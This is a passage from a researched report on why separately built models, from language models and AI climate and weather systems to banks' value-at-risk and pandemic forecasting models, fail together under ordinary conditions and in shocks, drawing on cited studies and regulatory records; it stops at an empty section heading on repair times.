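Models can be wrong together because a question is hard for almost any model or because they share more specific similarities, and several researchers have tried to separate the two. The largest attempt is *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), which the research site Future Shock published in August. It covers 395 models and 27,842 questions, though only about 4 per cent of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to compare. Among those pairs, the median chance-adjusted agreement was 0.498.

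Zinner then fitted a statistical model borrowed from the study of school exams. It gives each question one number for difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then uses these to predict how likely each model is to answer correctly. The median correlation between two models' residuals, meaning what remains after subtracting the predictions, was -0.018, or practically zero. In a separate test, ten models answered 1,500 new questions, and a small positive link of 0.068 remained between models from different families. The groups of models that tended to fail together had almost no relation to which company made them.

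Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found something similar when they reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Allowing for question difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. But they warn against concluding that the models are independent. Nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, so researchers infer it from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard.

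When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared to have almost no excess correlation, even though they probably share much of their design and training data. The correlation emerged only when the researchers added models from other companies, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models found hard. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can make any pattern of shared errors look like independence. For the Helm leaderboard, they could not tell whether the models lacked a common weakness or were all too similar to reveal one.

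Errors caused by difficult inputs harm anyone relying on several models as much as other errors do. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, controlling for difficulty would remove all correlation between the two systems' failures. Yet in normal times the systems fail together 11.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Adjusting for case difficulty would be misleading in a shock. If a pandemic caused every lender's model to misjudge the same borrowers, the statistical model would classify those borrowers as difficult, leaving little or no correlation after the adjustment. The raw joint error rate and the all-wrong rate would show the failure. The adjusted figure is useful for the narrower purpose of judging whether replacing one of the current models with another would help. A value near zero suggests it would help little, unless the new model has trouble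 with different cases.

### The same wrong evidence

Zinner also tested whether shared false information makes models fail together, by giving every model in a group the same wrong evidence in one condition and separately drawn wrong evidence in another. The questions and the amount of error were the same in both. In a group of nine older models, shared evidence modestly increased the overlap in failures, but the result did not meet the study's own standard for confirmation. In a group of six newer models, the result was compatible with no change, but that test had only 100 questions, too few to detect a modest effect.

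*When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, September 2026) reports a larger follow-up experiment. Eight deployed models received records containing a deliberate error and had to flag the error, locate it and supply the correct replacement in a set format. In one condition, all eight received the same corrupted version of a record, and in the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool. The analysis covered 1,677 records.

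| | Separately drawn errors | The same error |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that failed to repair a record | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| Records on which at least four of the eight failed | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| Records on which all eight failed | 4.6% | 7.0% |

Giving every model the same error barely changed their average failure rate, but the number of records that no model repaired rose from 77 to 117. Monitoring each model separately would not have revealed this increase. Even with separately drawn errors, all eight models failed together about three times as often as they would have if each had failed independently 59 per cent of the time, probably because some records were harder to repair than others.

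The experiment did not meet all the conditions Zinner had set for confirming the result, and the comparison of all-eight failures was added to the analysis later. The scoring was also strict, so a model that reached the right final answer could still fail for not supplying the repair in the required form. For wrong final answers, the evidence was inconclusive that sharing the error made failures more concentrated.

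Most shared errors in Zinner's experiment affected only some of the eight models, whereas the corrupted feed in the previous section's worst case defeated every model. Zinner had also expected that giving models different sources would reduce shared failures more than replacing one deployed model with another, but two tests showed the opposite. Varying the sources may therefore be a weaker safeguard than the worst-case analysis suggests, at least when the models can recognise bad evidence.

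All of these studies took place in ordinary conditions, so their results are a baseline. The leaderboards use exam questions with settled answers, and Zinner's corrupted records were synthetic. Some of Spiro's forecasting questions date from the pandemic, but the models answered them in 2025, when text about the pandemic had long been available for training. If a shock raised the error rate of the two models in the first example from 20 to 50 per cent and left their correlation at 0.375, they would be wrong together 34 per cent of the time instead of 10. None of these studies tested whether the correlation would stay the same in a shock.

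## Whether changed conditions make models fail alike or differently

A shock could raise or lower the correlation between models' errors. If every model has learned the same relation and the shock breaks it, they will all be wrong in the same direction and by about the same amount. If the shock brings inputs unlike anything in the training data, models that used to agree may give very different answers. Experiments have mostly tested unfamiliar inputs, so there is less evidence about broken relations.

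### When a relation breaks

Suppose several teams predict an outcome y from the same facts x, and that in normal times y = f(x). Each team has enough data to come close to f, so model i predicts f(x) + eᵢ, where eᵢ is that model's own error. A shock then changes the relation to y = h(x). Model i is now off by

f(x) + eᵢ − h(x) = b + eᵢ

where b = f(x) − h(x) is the old relation minus the new one. Every model has the same b, because b depends only on what changed in the world. If the models' own errors average zero and are unrelated to b and to each other, each model's average squared error is E[b²] + E[e²]. The shared fraction of it is

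E[b²] / (E[b²] + E[e²])

The table keeps E[e²] at 1 and makes the change in the relation larger from row to row.

| E[b²] | Shared fraction | Squared error of one model | Squared error of ten models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9.1 |

Averaging ten models removes 72 per cent of the squared error when the relation changes slightly, but 9 per cent after the largest change.

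Better models raise the shared fraction further. If E[b²] is 1 and every team cuts its own squared error from 1 to 0.25, the fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Each model is more accurate, but adding a second one helps less. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes. However, their tests involved no shock, and accurate models may also make similar mistakes because they get only the hardest questions wrong.

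The weakening link between unemployment and car loan defaults shows how b grows with a crisis. Each extra point of unemployment went with almost 10 per cent more default risk just before the pandemic, but only about 3 per cent more after 2020. If unemployment rises by ten points, the earlier link implies roughly two and a half times the usual risk, while the later one implies a risk about a third above the usual. A lender relying on data from before 2020 would overestimate the later risk, however good the data.

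An error correlation calculated across borrowers can miss a bias common to all the models. If this bias, b, is the same for every borrower, only the models' own errors vary between borrowers, so the correlation is zero even though all the models overstate defaults. The shared fraction does include the common bias.

The derivation assumes that all the teams have learned the same relation. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) built eight models of Californian house prices, each omitting a different input, and the errors of all eight were still moderately to strongly correlated. This suggests that teams can learn the same relation even when their inputs differ somewhat. The experiment used ordinary test data, so it doesn't show what a shock would do.

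### When the data give no guidance

Sometimes many different models fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They contrast it with structural failure, in which the training data point to the wrong relation, so identically trained models should show the same defects.

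Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not β or D separately.

Suppose infections grow at a rate of about 0.2 a day. One team assumes that people are infectious for two days, which gives a transmission rate (β) of 0.7. Another assumes ten days, which gives 0.3. Both models fit the early data perfectly, but the first predicts that about 4.5 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30 per cent. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, some models with identical early fits predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

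When a relationship between variables breaks down, models can also fail differently if they relied on different indicators of the same thing. One lender's model might predict defaults from unemployment and another's from missed rent payments, two measures that normally rise and fall together. If the government starts paying unemployed people's wages, the first model will overstate defaults while the second may still work.

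Emergency policies are the most likely source of shared error. A payment holiday, an export ban or a price cap changes what familiar facts imply for every model at once. A virus with unfamiliar symptoms, or a war that closes a shipping route for the first time, leaves models with less guidance, so their errors are more likely to differ. Most large crises bring both kinds of change. In a pandemic, forecasts of infections may differ widely at first, and once governments respond, forecasts of loan defaults may all be wrong in the same direction.

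Unfamiliar inputs do not always make models' answers diverge, however. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found, on eight data sets of images and text, that a neural network's predictions often drift towards one constant answer as inputs become less like the training data. This answer is usually close to the best guess the network could make without using the input. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, and these fade from layer to layer until the fixed numbers added at each layer determine most of the output.

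Kang and colleagues compared each network with its own constant, not with networks from other builders. But builders who train on the same history should end up with nearly the same constant. If 2 per cent of borrowers defaulted in the training years, several lenders' networks might all predict something near 2 per cent for unfamiliar borrowers, even if 10 per cent are about to default. The pattern has exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool a network. In a classifier, the constant is a low-confidence answer, which could warn staff if the system displays its confidence.

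### Less agreement and more shared mistakes

Two models agree when they give the same answer, right or wrong. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured agreement for hundreds of neural networks on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, such as images with added fog or satellite photographs from other places and years. On six of the eight shifts in the paper's main results, agreement on the ordinary test predicted agreement after the shift almost perfectly. After a standard rescaling, the relationship was a straight line with nearly the same slope and position as the line for accuracy, and agreement fell when accuracy fell.

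The pattern broke down for images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, where accuracy in the ordinary test was also a poor guide. It held only for neural networks, and the two lines did not match for other kinds of model.

Lower agreement might suggest that the models had stopped failing together, but agreement includes the cases that both get right. If two models each have an error rate of e, and they agree on a share g of all inputs, then

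share both get wrong + share with the same wrong answer = g + 2e − 1

Suppose two networks are each right on 90 per cent of ordinary inputs and agree on 90 per cent, and that a shift lowers both figures to 60 per cent, as agreement-on-the-line would predict. The share of inputs on which both are wrong then rises from between 5 and 10 per cent to between 20 and 40 per cent. Someone who tracked only agreement would see the networks agreeing less often, even though they were failing together at least twice as often.

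The same formula applies to figures that D'Amour and colleagues published. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT. They then tested the copies on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. The last two columns give the ranges the formula allows.

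| Classifier and test | One copy is wrong | Two copies disagree | Both are wrong | Both give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 24% | 16% | 16–24% | 8–16% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74% | 51% | 49–74% | 23–49% |
| BiT, ordinary photographs | 14% | 6% | 11–14% | 7–11% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48% | 25% | 35–48% | 23–35% |

Disagreements and identical mistakes were both more common on ObjectNet than on the ordinary test, so an operator who compared two copies would catch more errors but also miss more. The two tests are not fully comparable, because ObjectNet covers only 113 of the object types in the ordinary test, and the copies disagreed more often on those types even in ordinary photographs. Identical mistakes would still have increased if the ResNet-50 copies got more than about 65 per cent of the ordinary photographs of those objects right, and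 the BiT copies more than about 73 per cent.

These figures can't show whether wrong answers became more or less alike when both copies erred. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, come closer to answering that. They tested three networks of different designs on clean images and on images corrupted with simulated water drops, lines and other patterns. For misclassified images, they scored how much the three answers differed, with 0 meaning all three were the same. The score was 0.51 on clean images and between 0.67 and 0.77 on corrupted ones.

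Three networks of one design, trained to give different answers, also varied more in their answers on corrupted images, but less than the group with mixed designs did. Different designs therefore made wrong answers more varied under changed conditions, which would help anyone who detects errors by comparing outputs. But the corrupted images also caused many more errors, so identical mistakes could still have become more common overall.

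More varied answers did not reliably make the group more accurate. Rosales and colleagues formed 364 groups of three from 14 networks, and a group's majority vote was usually less accurate than its best member. Training networks to disagree did not make a group more resistant to damaged images. A training method that rewarded the accuracy of each member and of the group did help with three of the four kinds of damage. The members' average accuracy predicted the benefit of combining them better than either of two measures of diversity did.

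Models built from the same base model can keep agreeing with each other under a shift even as their accuracy falls. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lightly fine-tuned individual base models many times. When the copies differed only in the order of their training data, or in which random tenth of the data they received, their agreement fell much less than their accuracy under the shift. Agreement fell in line with accuracy only when each copy's last layer started from different random values.

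Two companies that adapt the same base model to their own samples of similar customers could be in a similar position. In the example above, if accuracy fell to 60 per cent while agreement stayed at 90 per cent, both models would give the same wrong answer on at least 30 per cent of inputs. The experiment used language models that were small or are now old, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

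All these image tests change the inputs without changing the right answers, since a taxi is still a taxi when there is water on the lens. Kang and colleagues likewise assume that the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed. The tests therefore offer some evidence that models give different wrong answers when inputs are unfamiliar, but almost none about how models would fail in a crisis that changes the right answers for familiar inputs.

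### Climate models in a warmer world

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models from six groups. The AI parts of all eight had to learn only from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, using data from 1979 to 2014. Each model received the sea surface temperature and had to simulate the atmosphere above it. The designs ranged from hybrids with a conventional physics core to generators similar to those that make AI images.

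The models performed similarly on many measures of the historical climate. Most of them produced temperatures that were too low for 2015 to 2024, a mild shift to warmer years outside the training data. The derivation predicts errors in the same direction if the models have learned too weak a link between the sea and the air.

Then each group ran its models with the whole sea surface 2 °C or 4 °C warmer than in the record, and the results diverged. Two models, NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM, came fairly close to a conventional physics model, in which land warms more than the sea. Two versions of ArchesWeather produced warming without the extra rise over land. The other three models in the comparison, from the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, made the land cooler, which is physically implausible. (The eighth, NeuralGCM, shares its underlying simulation with NeuralGCM-HRD.)

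The models' failures were only partly shared. Three models from different organisations wrongly cooled the land, so a user who checked one of them against another would have seen them agree. Henn and colleagues considered whether the cause was how each model fills in sea temperatures over land. That did not fully explain the pattern, because two of the three use a constant there, but so does ArchesWeather, which did not cool the land.

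The three models that cooled the land also did worse than the others in the milder test, reproducing the actual warming after 2014 less accurately. A buyer could look for such warning signs by testing models on the most unusual recent period available. Nobody knows exactly how the atmosphere would respond to a uniformly warmer sea, so the physics model is only a plausible standard, and the experiment can't provide exact error correlations.

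### Weather models and broken records

Weather forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models of very different designs from 30 starting dates across the seasons. They calculated almost the same shared fraction as in the derivation, using the ten models' average error in place of b. Ten models with unrelated errors would give a fraction of 0.1. For the height of a standard pressure level in the atmosphere, the fraction was about 0.50 for forecasts one day ahead, 0.60 for five days and 0.59 for fifteen.

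Garg and colleagues attribute the shared part mainly to the unpredictability of the weather. An event that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster a similar error, as with Spiro's forecasting questions. The ten models also started from the same estimate of current conditions. The study has no physics-based model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the overlap comes from what the AI models learned.

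They also argue mathematically that models trained on past data underestimate record-breaking extremes by an amount proportional to how far the event exceeds the record. Forecasts of two heatwaves and two severe cold spells between 2021 and 2023 showed this pattern. If the models fall short by half a degree for every degree above the old record, and each also has its own typical error of one degree, the shared fraction is 0.2 at one degree above the record and 0.9 at six degrees. The models would therefore fail most alike in the most extreme heat, when accurate warnings matter most.

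Later evidence goes against that prediction. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) tested AI models that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. The models' probabilities for extreme heat were well calibrated, meaning that events occurred about as often as forecast, and the models missed far fewer record events than a leading physics-based system. AI models may still have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data, but this does not currently make them worse than the physics-based alternative.

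The two findings are partly compatible, since Garg and colleagues did not compare AI with physics-based models. The newer result weakens the claim that every model trained on the past must miss records badly. It does not show whether the AI models miss the same records, which matters to a forecaster who uses one to check another.

### What would settle the question

In a decisive experiment, several teams would build models for the same task without contact with each other, using only records from before a crisis. Only some of the teams would share a base model or data supplier. A referee would then freeze the models and run them all on the same cases with known outcomes, some from a quiet period after training and some from the crisis.

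The main results would be the joint error rate, the all-wrong rate and the share of cases in which the models err in the same direction. Joint failures can become more common simply because every model gets worse, even if the models' errors are no more closely linked than before, so the referee would also need a measure that allows for this. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses one called error consistency, or κ:

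κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of cases that two models both get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. For two models that are each wrong on 20 per cent of cases and both wrong on 10 per cent, the observed share is 0.80 and the expected share is 0.68, so κ is 0.375. When two models have the same error rate, κ equals their error correlation. If κ rose in the crisis, the models would be failing together more often than their higher error rates alone would explain.

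The referee could also separate the two mechanisms by dividing the crisis cases into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Shared errors on borrowers who look just like earlier borrowers would suggest that the relation had changed. Errors on borrowers unlike any in the training data would show whether models make the same mistakes or different ones when they have to extrapolate.

No one appears to have published this whole experiment for a pandemic, a war or a market panic. The climate comparison has separate teams, a common record and a severe shift, but no true outcomes for that shift. The study of car loan defaults has a model fitted to data up to 2019 and the true outcomes for 2020 and 2021, but only one type of model. Extending it to models from ten separate teams would be an inexpensive start. Even with a million borrowers, it would cover only one shock, so it couldn't show how much the overlap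 varies between crises.

Language models are harder to test on past crises because their training text usually describes what happened. Researchers could instead keep copies of today's models and give them all the same questions when the next shock begins. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* used 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts to estimate how differently the models generate text. Pairs that differed more were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten families of ordinary tests, with an average partial correlation of -0.22. Testing the saved copies could show whether such pairs also make different mistakes in a shock, which is not yet known.

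## What past pandemics, wars and market panics did to models in use

In March 2020, banks in many countries were using their own risk models when the same market crash hit, and supervisors counted the models' failures by a common rule. This is the closest record from a past crisis to the experiment described in the previous section. Electricity companies, epidemic forecasters, hospitals and lenders also measured how well their models performed during the pandemic, but they used different standards, and in some cases they measured only because something had already gone wrong.

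### Counting the days when losses exceed the estimate

A bank's value-at-risk (VaR) model estimates a loss that its trading portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. If the estimate is $50 million and the portfolio loses $60 million, the bank has a breach, also called a backtesting exception. A correct model should average 2.5 breaches in a year of 250 trading days, and about 0.6 in the 62 trading days of the first quarter of 2020.

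US rules allow a bank four breaches in 250 days without penalty, though even a correct model would exceed that number by chance about 11 per cent of the time. More than four breaches raise the capital the bank must hold against trading losses, and ten or more raise it by a third.

In the first quarter of 2020, nine systemically important banks in the United States had 57 value-at-risk breaches, according to Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, a Federal Reserve note. Nine correct models would have produced five or six. The Risk.net article *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1* gives figures by bank for a slightly different group. Wells Fargo had eight breaches, JP Morgan and Bank of America seven each, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley six each, Citi and State Street four each, and BNY Mellon none. A correct model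 has about a one in 280 chance of four or more breaches in a quarter, yet seven of these eight banks had that many. State Street, like BNY Mellon, mainly looks after other investors' assets, so the type of business alone doesn't explain why BNY Mellon had no breaches.

The banks' breaches fell in the same weeks more than on the same days. Most occurred between 6 and 27 March, a period with 16 trading days. Even if all 57 had occurred then, an average of only 3.6 of the nine banks would have breached each day. The banks held different portfolios, and the crash hit different markets at different times. Losses on interest rates came early and losses on shares later, while losses on corporate credit continued throughout and contributed to 50 of the 57 breaches.

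Supervisors count a breach only when a loss exceeds the VaR estimate, so every breach is an error in the same direction, and a model that overstates risk never breaches. Abboud and colleagues cite research showing that banks' VaR estimates were too cautious before and after the 2008 financial crisis, and this caution may have reduced the number of breaches in 2020.

### Separate models with the same recent past

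Banks build their own VaR models and have some choice of method. finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike* notes that UBS and Credit Suisse used methods too different for their VaR figures to be directly comparable. Both banks still had breaches in March 2020. Despite having a choice, 72 per cent of the 54 banks in a 2020 European Banking Authority exercise used the same method, historical simulation, according to Risk.net's *Most EU banks use historical simulation approach to VAR*.

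Historical simulation applies each day's market moves from a past period, often about a year, to the bank's current portfolio and ranks the resulting losses. With 250 days of data, the value at risk (VaR) is roughly the third-largest loss. Suppose the three largest losses after a calm year are $22 million, $21 million and $20 million, so the VaR is $20 million. If a crisis then causes losses of $60 million a day, the first loss raises the VaR only to $21 million, the second raises it to $22 million, and the third raises it to $60 million. Losses therefore exceed the VaR on three days before it reaches the crisis level, and on more days if they keep growing. Two banks that built their models independently will both have this delay if they use the same method and data from the same calm year.

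Abboud and colleagues tested whether other methods would have done better. They applied several simple models to an equal mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds, and to each asset class separately. One type, GARCH, re-estimates volatility every day and gives extra weight to the latest market swings.

| Model | Breaches, mixed portfolio | Breaches, US government bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 9 | 4 |
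| GARCH, parameters updated daily | 6 | 1 |
| GARCH, parameters from 2019 | 9 | 2 |
| GARCH, parameters from 2019 and data a week old | 11 | 2 |
| Expected from a correct model | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Switching from historical simulation to a GARCH model updated daily removed a third of the breaches on the mixed portfolio, but left about ten times as many as a correct model would produce. The updated GARCH model performed well on government bonds alone. Its advantage on the mixed portfolio came entirely from the updated parameters, since GARCH with 2019 parameters did no better than historical simulation. During March, GARCH's weight on the latest swing rose from 0.29 to 0.39, which suggests that the relation between one day's volatility and the next day's had changed.

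### Unusual markets or slow models

US regulators concluded that the breaches mainly reflected extraordinary markets rather than badly built models. The size of the market moves supports that conclusion. On 12 March 2020 the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices, rose by 24.9 points. During the 2007–2009 crisis, it had risen by more than 7 points on only about one day in a hundred. A model whose data included 2008 would still have underestimated many of the moves in March 2020.

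*Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) uses data from individual trading desks and finds that a desk's breaches over the previous ten business days helped to predict its future ones, more strongly so during the pandemic. If a model is correct, the chance of a breach is 1 per cent every day, regardless of earlier breaches. The banks' models were therefore missing information that was already available.

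Both explanations can be right. No common method could have avoided the first breaches, but faster updating would probably have prevented some of the later ones. A bank facing a penalty from its supervisor can fairly argue that other models would have failed too. But this also makes a second model an unreliable check on the first, because a bank that had run two of these standard models side by side would often have seen both fail.

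The counts also can't separate the pandemic's direct effect on prices from the effect of many investors selling at once, as quantitative funds did in August 2007.

### Why the breaches did little damage

A breach is a loss on the portfolio as it stood the evening before, so it excludes profits on trades made during the day. VaR models failed in both 2008 and March 2020, but trading volumes dried up in 2008 and banks lost heavily. In March 2020 volumes rose, and Abboud and colleagues find that the largest banks' profits on new trades more than made up for their losses on old positions.

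The penalty for breaches could have done more harm than the losses. It would have raised capital requirements for the nine banks and their peers by about $3.3 billion, or 9 per cent of the total for market risk, just when regulators wanted them to keep trading and lending. US regulators first froze the penalty at its end-2019 level, and later disregarded all breaches between 6 and 27 March. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority announced relief on 30 March after seeing more breaches across the industry, as Vester and Lovegrove (2020) report in *PRA statements on approach to VAR back-testing exceptions*. The ECB (2020) followed on 16 April. These measures stopped the models' errors from automatically raising every bank's capital requirements at once, but did not make the models more accurate.

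### Electricity demand under lockdown

When France went into lockdown, electricity demand dropped within days. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) compares a dozen ways of forecasting it. The three researchers worked for the supplier EDF, whose main forecasting tool is a generalised additive model, which adds up the separate effects of temperature, day of the week, time of year and recent demand. They trained their version of the model on data from 2012 to August 2019. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

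| Forecast | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Model that adapts to each new day's data | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Model adjusted to match Italy's lockdown | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Model that treats every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix without the Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
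| Weighted mix with the Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

At first, almost all the models predicted too much demand because they had all learned what a working day looked like before the pandemic. The standard model kept overpredicting. The adaptive version quickly reduced its error, though the error was still about twice the normal level in the first month.

The Saturday model helped because it erred in the opposite direction. A weekday in lockdown resembled a Saturday with slightly higher demand, so this model predicted too little. On its own it was worse than the standard model in every period, but adding it to the mix cut the error in the first month by about a sixth. Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts this kind of benefit. No buyer would have chosen the Saturday model on its normal error of 8.33 per cent, and Obst and colleagues added it only after seeing how lockdown had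 changed demand.

Italy locked down a week before France, so Italian data could be used to adjust French models of electricity demand. Over the first two days, the adjusted model had a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and by May the adjusted model was less accurate than the standard one.

Year-ahead forecasts were harder to fix. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes French and German forecasts that based their estimate of the general level of demand on the spring of 2020. Demand soon recovered, but the forecasts stayed too low for much of the following year. A model that adapts quickly to a shock can therefore be wrong in the opposite direction once the shock passes. Adding the lockdown dates afterwards reduced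 the average error in France but did not solve the problem, because the dates can't be used to predict how much demand will change.

The French comparison comes from one team using one data set, so it doesn't show how separately built models behave. Other results suggest the problem was common. Obst and colleagues cite an adaptive model that forecast demand during lockdown much better than the French grid operator did. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) tested several kinds of day-ahead model and found that some errors almost tripled in lockdown. California's forecasts, however, improved in early 2020.

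### Forecasting the epidemic itself

The largest group of separately built models in these records was used to forecast the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, more than 90 teams submitted forecasts to a repository run with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), using varied methods, data and assumptions. Their data included the pandemic itself, so the shocks that tested their models were the moments when the epidemic changed course.

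*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. It compared each team with a baseline that repeated the previous week's count and put a wide range of uncertainty around it. For states and territories, only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline.

Most teams were wrong in the same direction, predicting too few cases when the epidemic was growing and too many when it was shrinking. Their prediction intervals were also too narrow. A 95 per cent interval should contain the actual figure 95 times in 100, but in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, theirs did so less than half the time. The baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most teams in these phases because its intervals were wider.

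Cases are one of the first signs that an epidemic is changing, so forecasters had little earlier evidence. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

The hub also published a combined forecast, the median of the teams' predictions. It was among the most reliable overall and beat the baseline in every phase of the epidemic. But when more than half the models predict too few cases, their median is too low as well. In November 2020, fewer than half of the reported state and territory figures fell within the combined forecast's 95 per cent interval, even one week ahead. After further failures, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021.

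One entry, LNQ-ens1, did better than the combined forecast. It merged three machine-learning models, using weights that its team chose by hand each week. Its intervals were close to the right width in growing, shrinking and stable phases. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before Delta and Omicron, so nobody knows how it would have performed in those waves. Forecasts of deaths were also more reliable than forecasts of cases, because rising cases give advance warning of rising deaths.

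Results from other countries also depended on the period. In Germany and Poland, most models struggled to beat a simple baseline for cases in autumn 2020, when restrictions were changing quickly, but the majority beat it for most targets early the next year, according to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that Australia's combined forecast performed worst in the country's first Omicron wave, even though that was the only period when all four teams contributed.

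### Hospitals and lenders

A single sepsis model used at 24 US hospitals behaved differently from place to place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent on average. Wong and colleagues found that it generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied much more at the smaller ones. Even identical systems may therefore not all fail in the same shock, because each one processes different cases.

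British banks provide a broader sample but a vaguer measure. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) leaves out the six insurers among the 32 survey responses, so the 35 per cent figure for harmed machine-learning models represents about nine of 26 banks. Those 26 banks held about 88 per cent of UK bank assets. Bholat and colleagues add that rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays meant traditional models needed recalibrating too.

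American banks had two ways of setting money aside for bad loans when the pandemic began. Under a new accounting rule, 199 of the banks in one comparison had to forecast losses over the whole life of each loan. Another 4,432 still counted losses mainly once they became probable. *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms*, from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that both groups set aside more in the first half of 2020, but the increase was significantly larger at the banks that had to forecast. In the second half, those banks reduced their provisions for almost every kind of loan, while the others were still adding to theirs.

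The forecasting banks raised and then lowered their loss estimates together as the economic outlook worsened and then improved. Banks using the older rule raised theirs more slowly and did not lower them that year. This doesn't make the older rule better, since banks using it recognised losses too late in 2008. Most of the 199 forecasting banks were large, so differences in their customers may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

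### War and tariffs

A war can disrupt trading models by moving prices. Risk.net's *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reports that banks' value-at-risk (VaR) breaches rose more sharply in April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, than at any time since the shock of the war in Ukraine in 2022. BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two breaches each that month. With a correct model, a bank would have two or more in about 2 per cent of months.

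This comparison ranks the two episodes but doesn't count the breaches of 2022, and it names only banks that had breaches. It suggests that the war made several banks' models fail, but it can't be used to estimate what share failed. It also doesn't cover navigation or logistics, which a war would disrupt in other ways. Jamming satellite signals, for example, would affect every receiver that depends on them, whoever built it.

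### How many failed together

Three of these records cover a whole group of separate organisations, including those whose models didn't fail. That makes them more useful than case studies, which researchers often begin because a model has failed. For each group, one can calculate the chance that five organisations picked at random all had models that failed. Unlike the binomial failure rate model, this calculation doesn't assume that the systems fail independently once the shock arrives.

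| Group | What counts as failure | Failed | Chance that all of a random five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR models at US banks, first quarter of 2020 | Four or more breaches | 7 of 8 | 38% |
| Teams forecasting COVID-19 cases by state, 2020–21 | Did not beat the baseline | 15 of 22 | 11% |
| UK banks using machine learning, August 2020 | Reported harm to model performance | 9 of 26 | 0.2% |

The criteria differ too much for a strict ranking. A forecast can lose to the baseline and still be useful, and a bank that reported harm may have meant one minor model out of many. But part of the difference probably comes from how directly the pandemic affected what each model predicts. VaR models predict market losses, which the crash changed. British banks also used machine learning for tasks such as answering customers and detecting money laundering, which the pandemic may have disrupted less.

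This means the 35 per cent from the Bank of England's survey is probably too low a value of p in the earlier five-system example if the systems predict what a shock changes. Among the VaR models, the share was close to 90 per cent, though one of the eight had no breaches.

### How long repairs took

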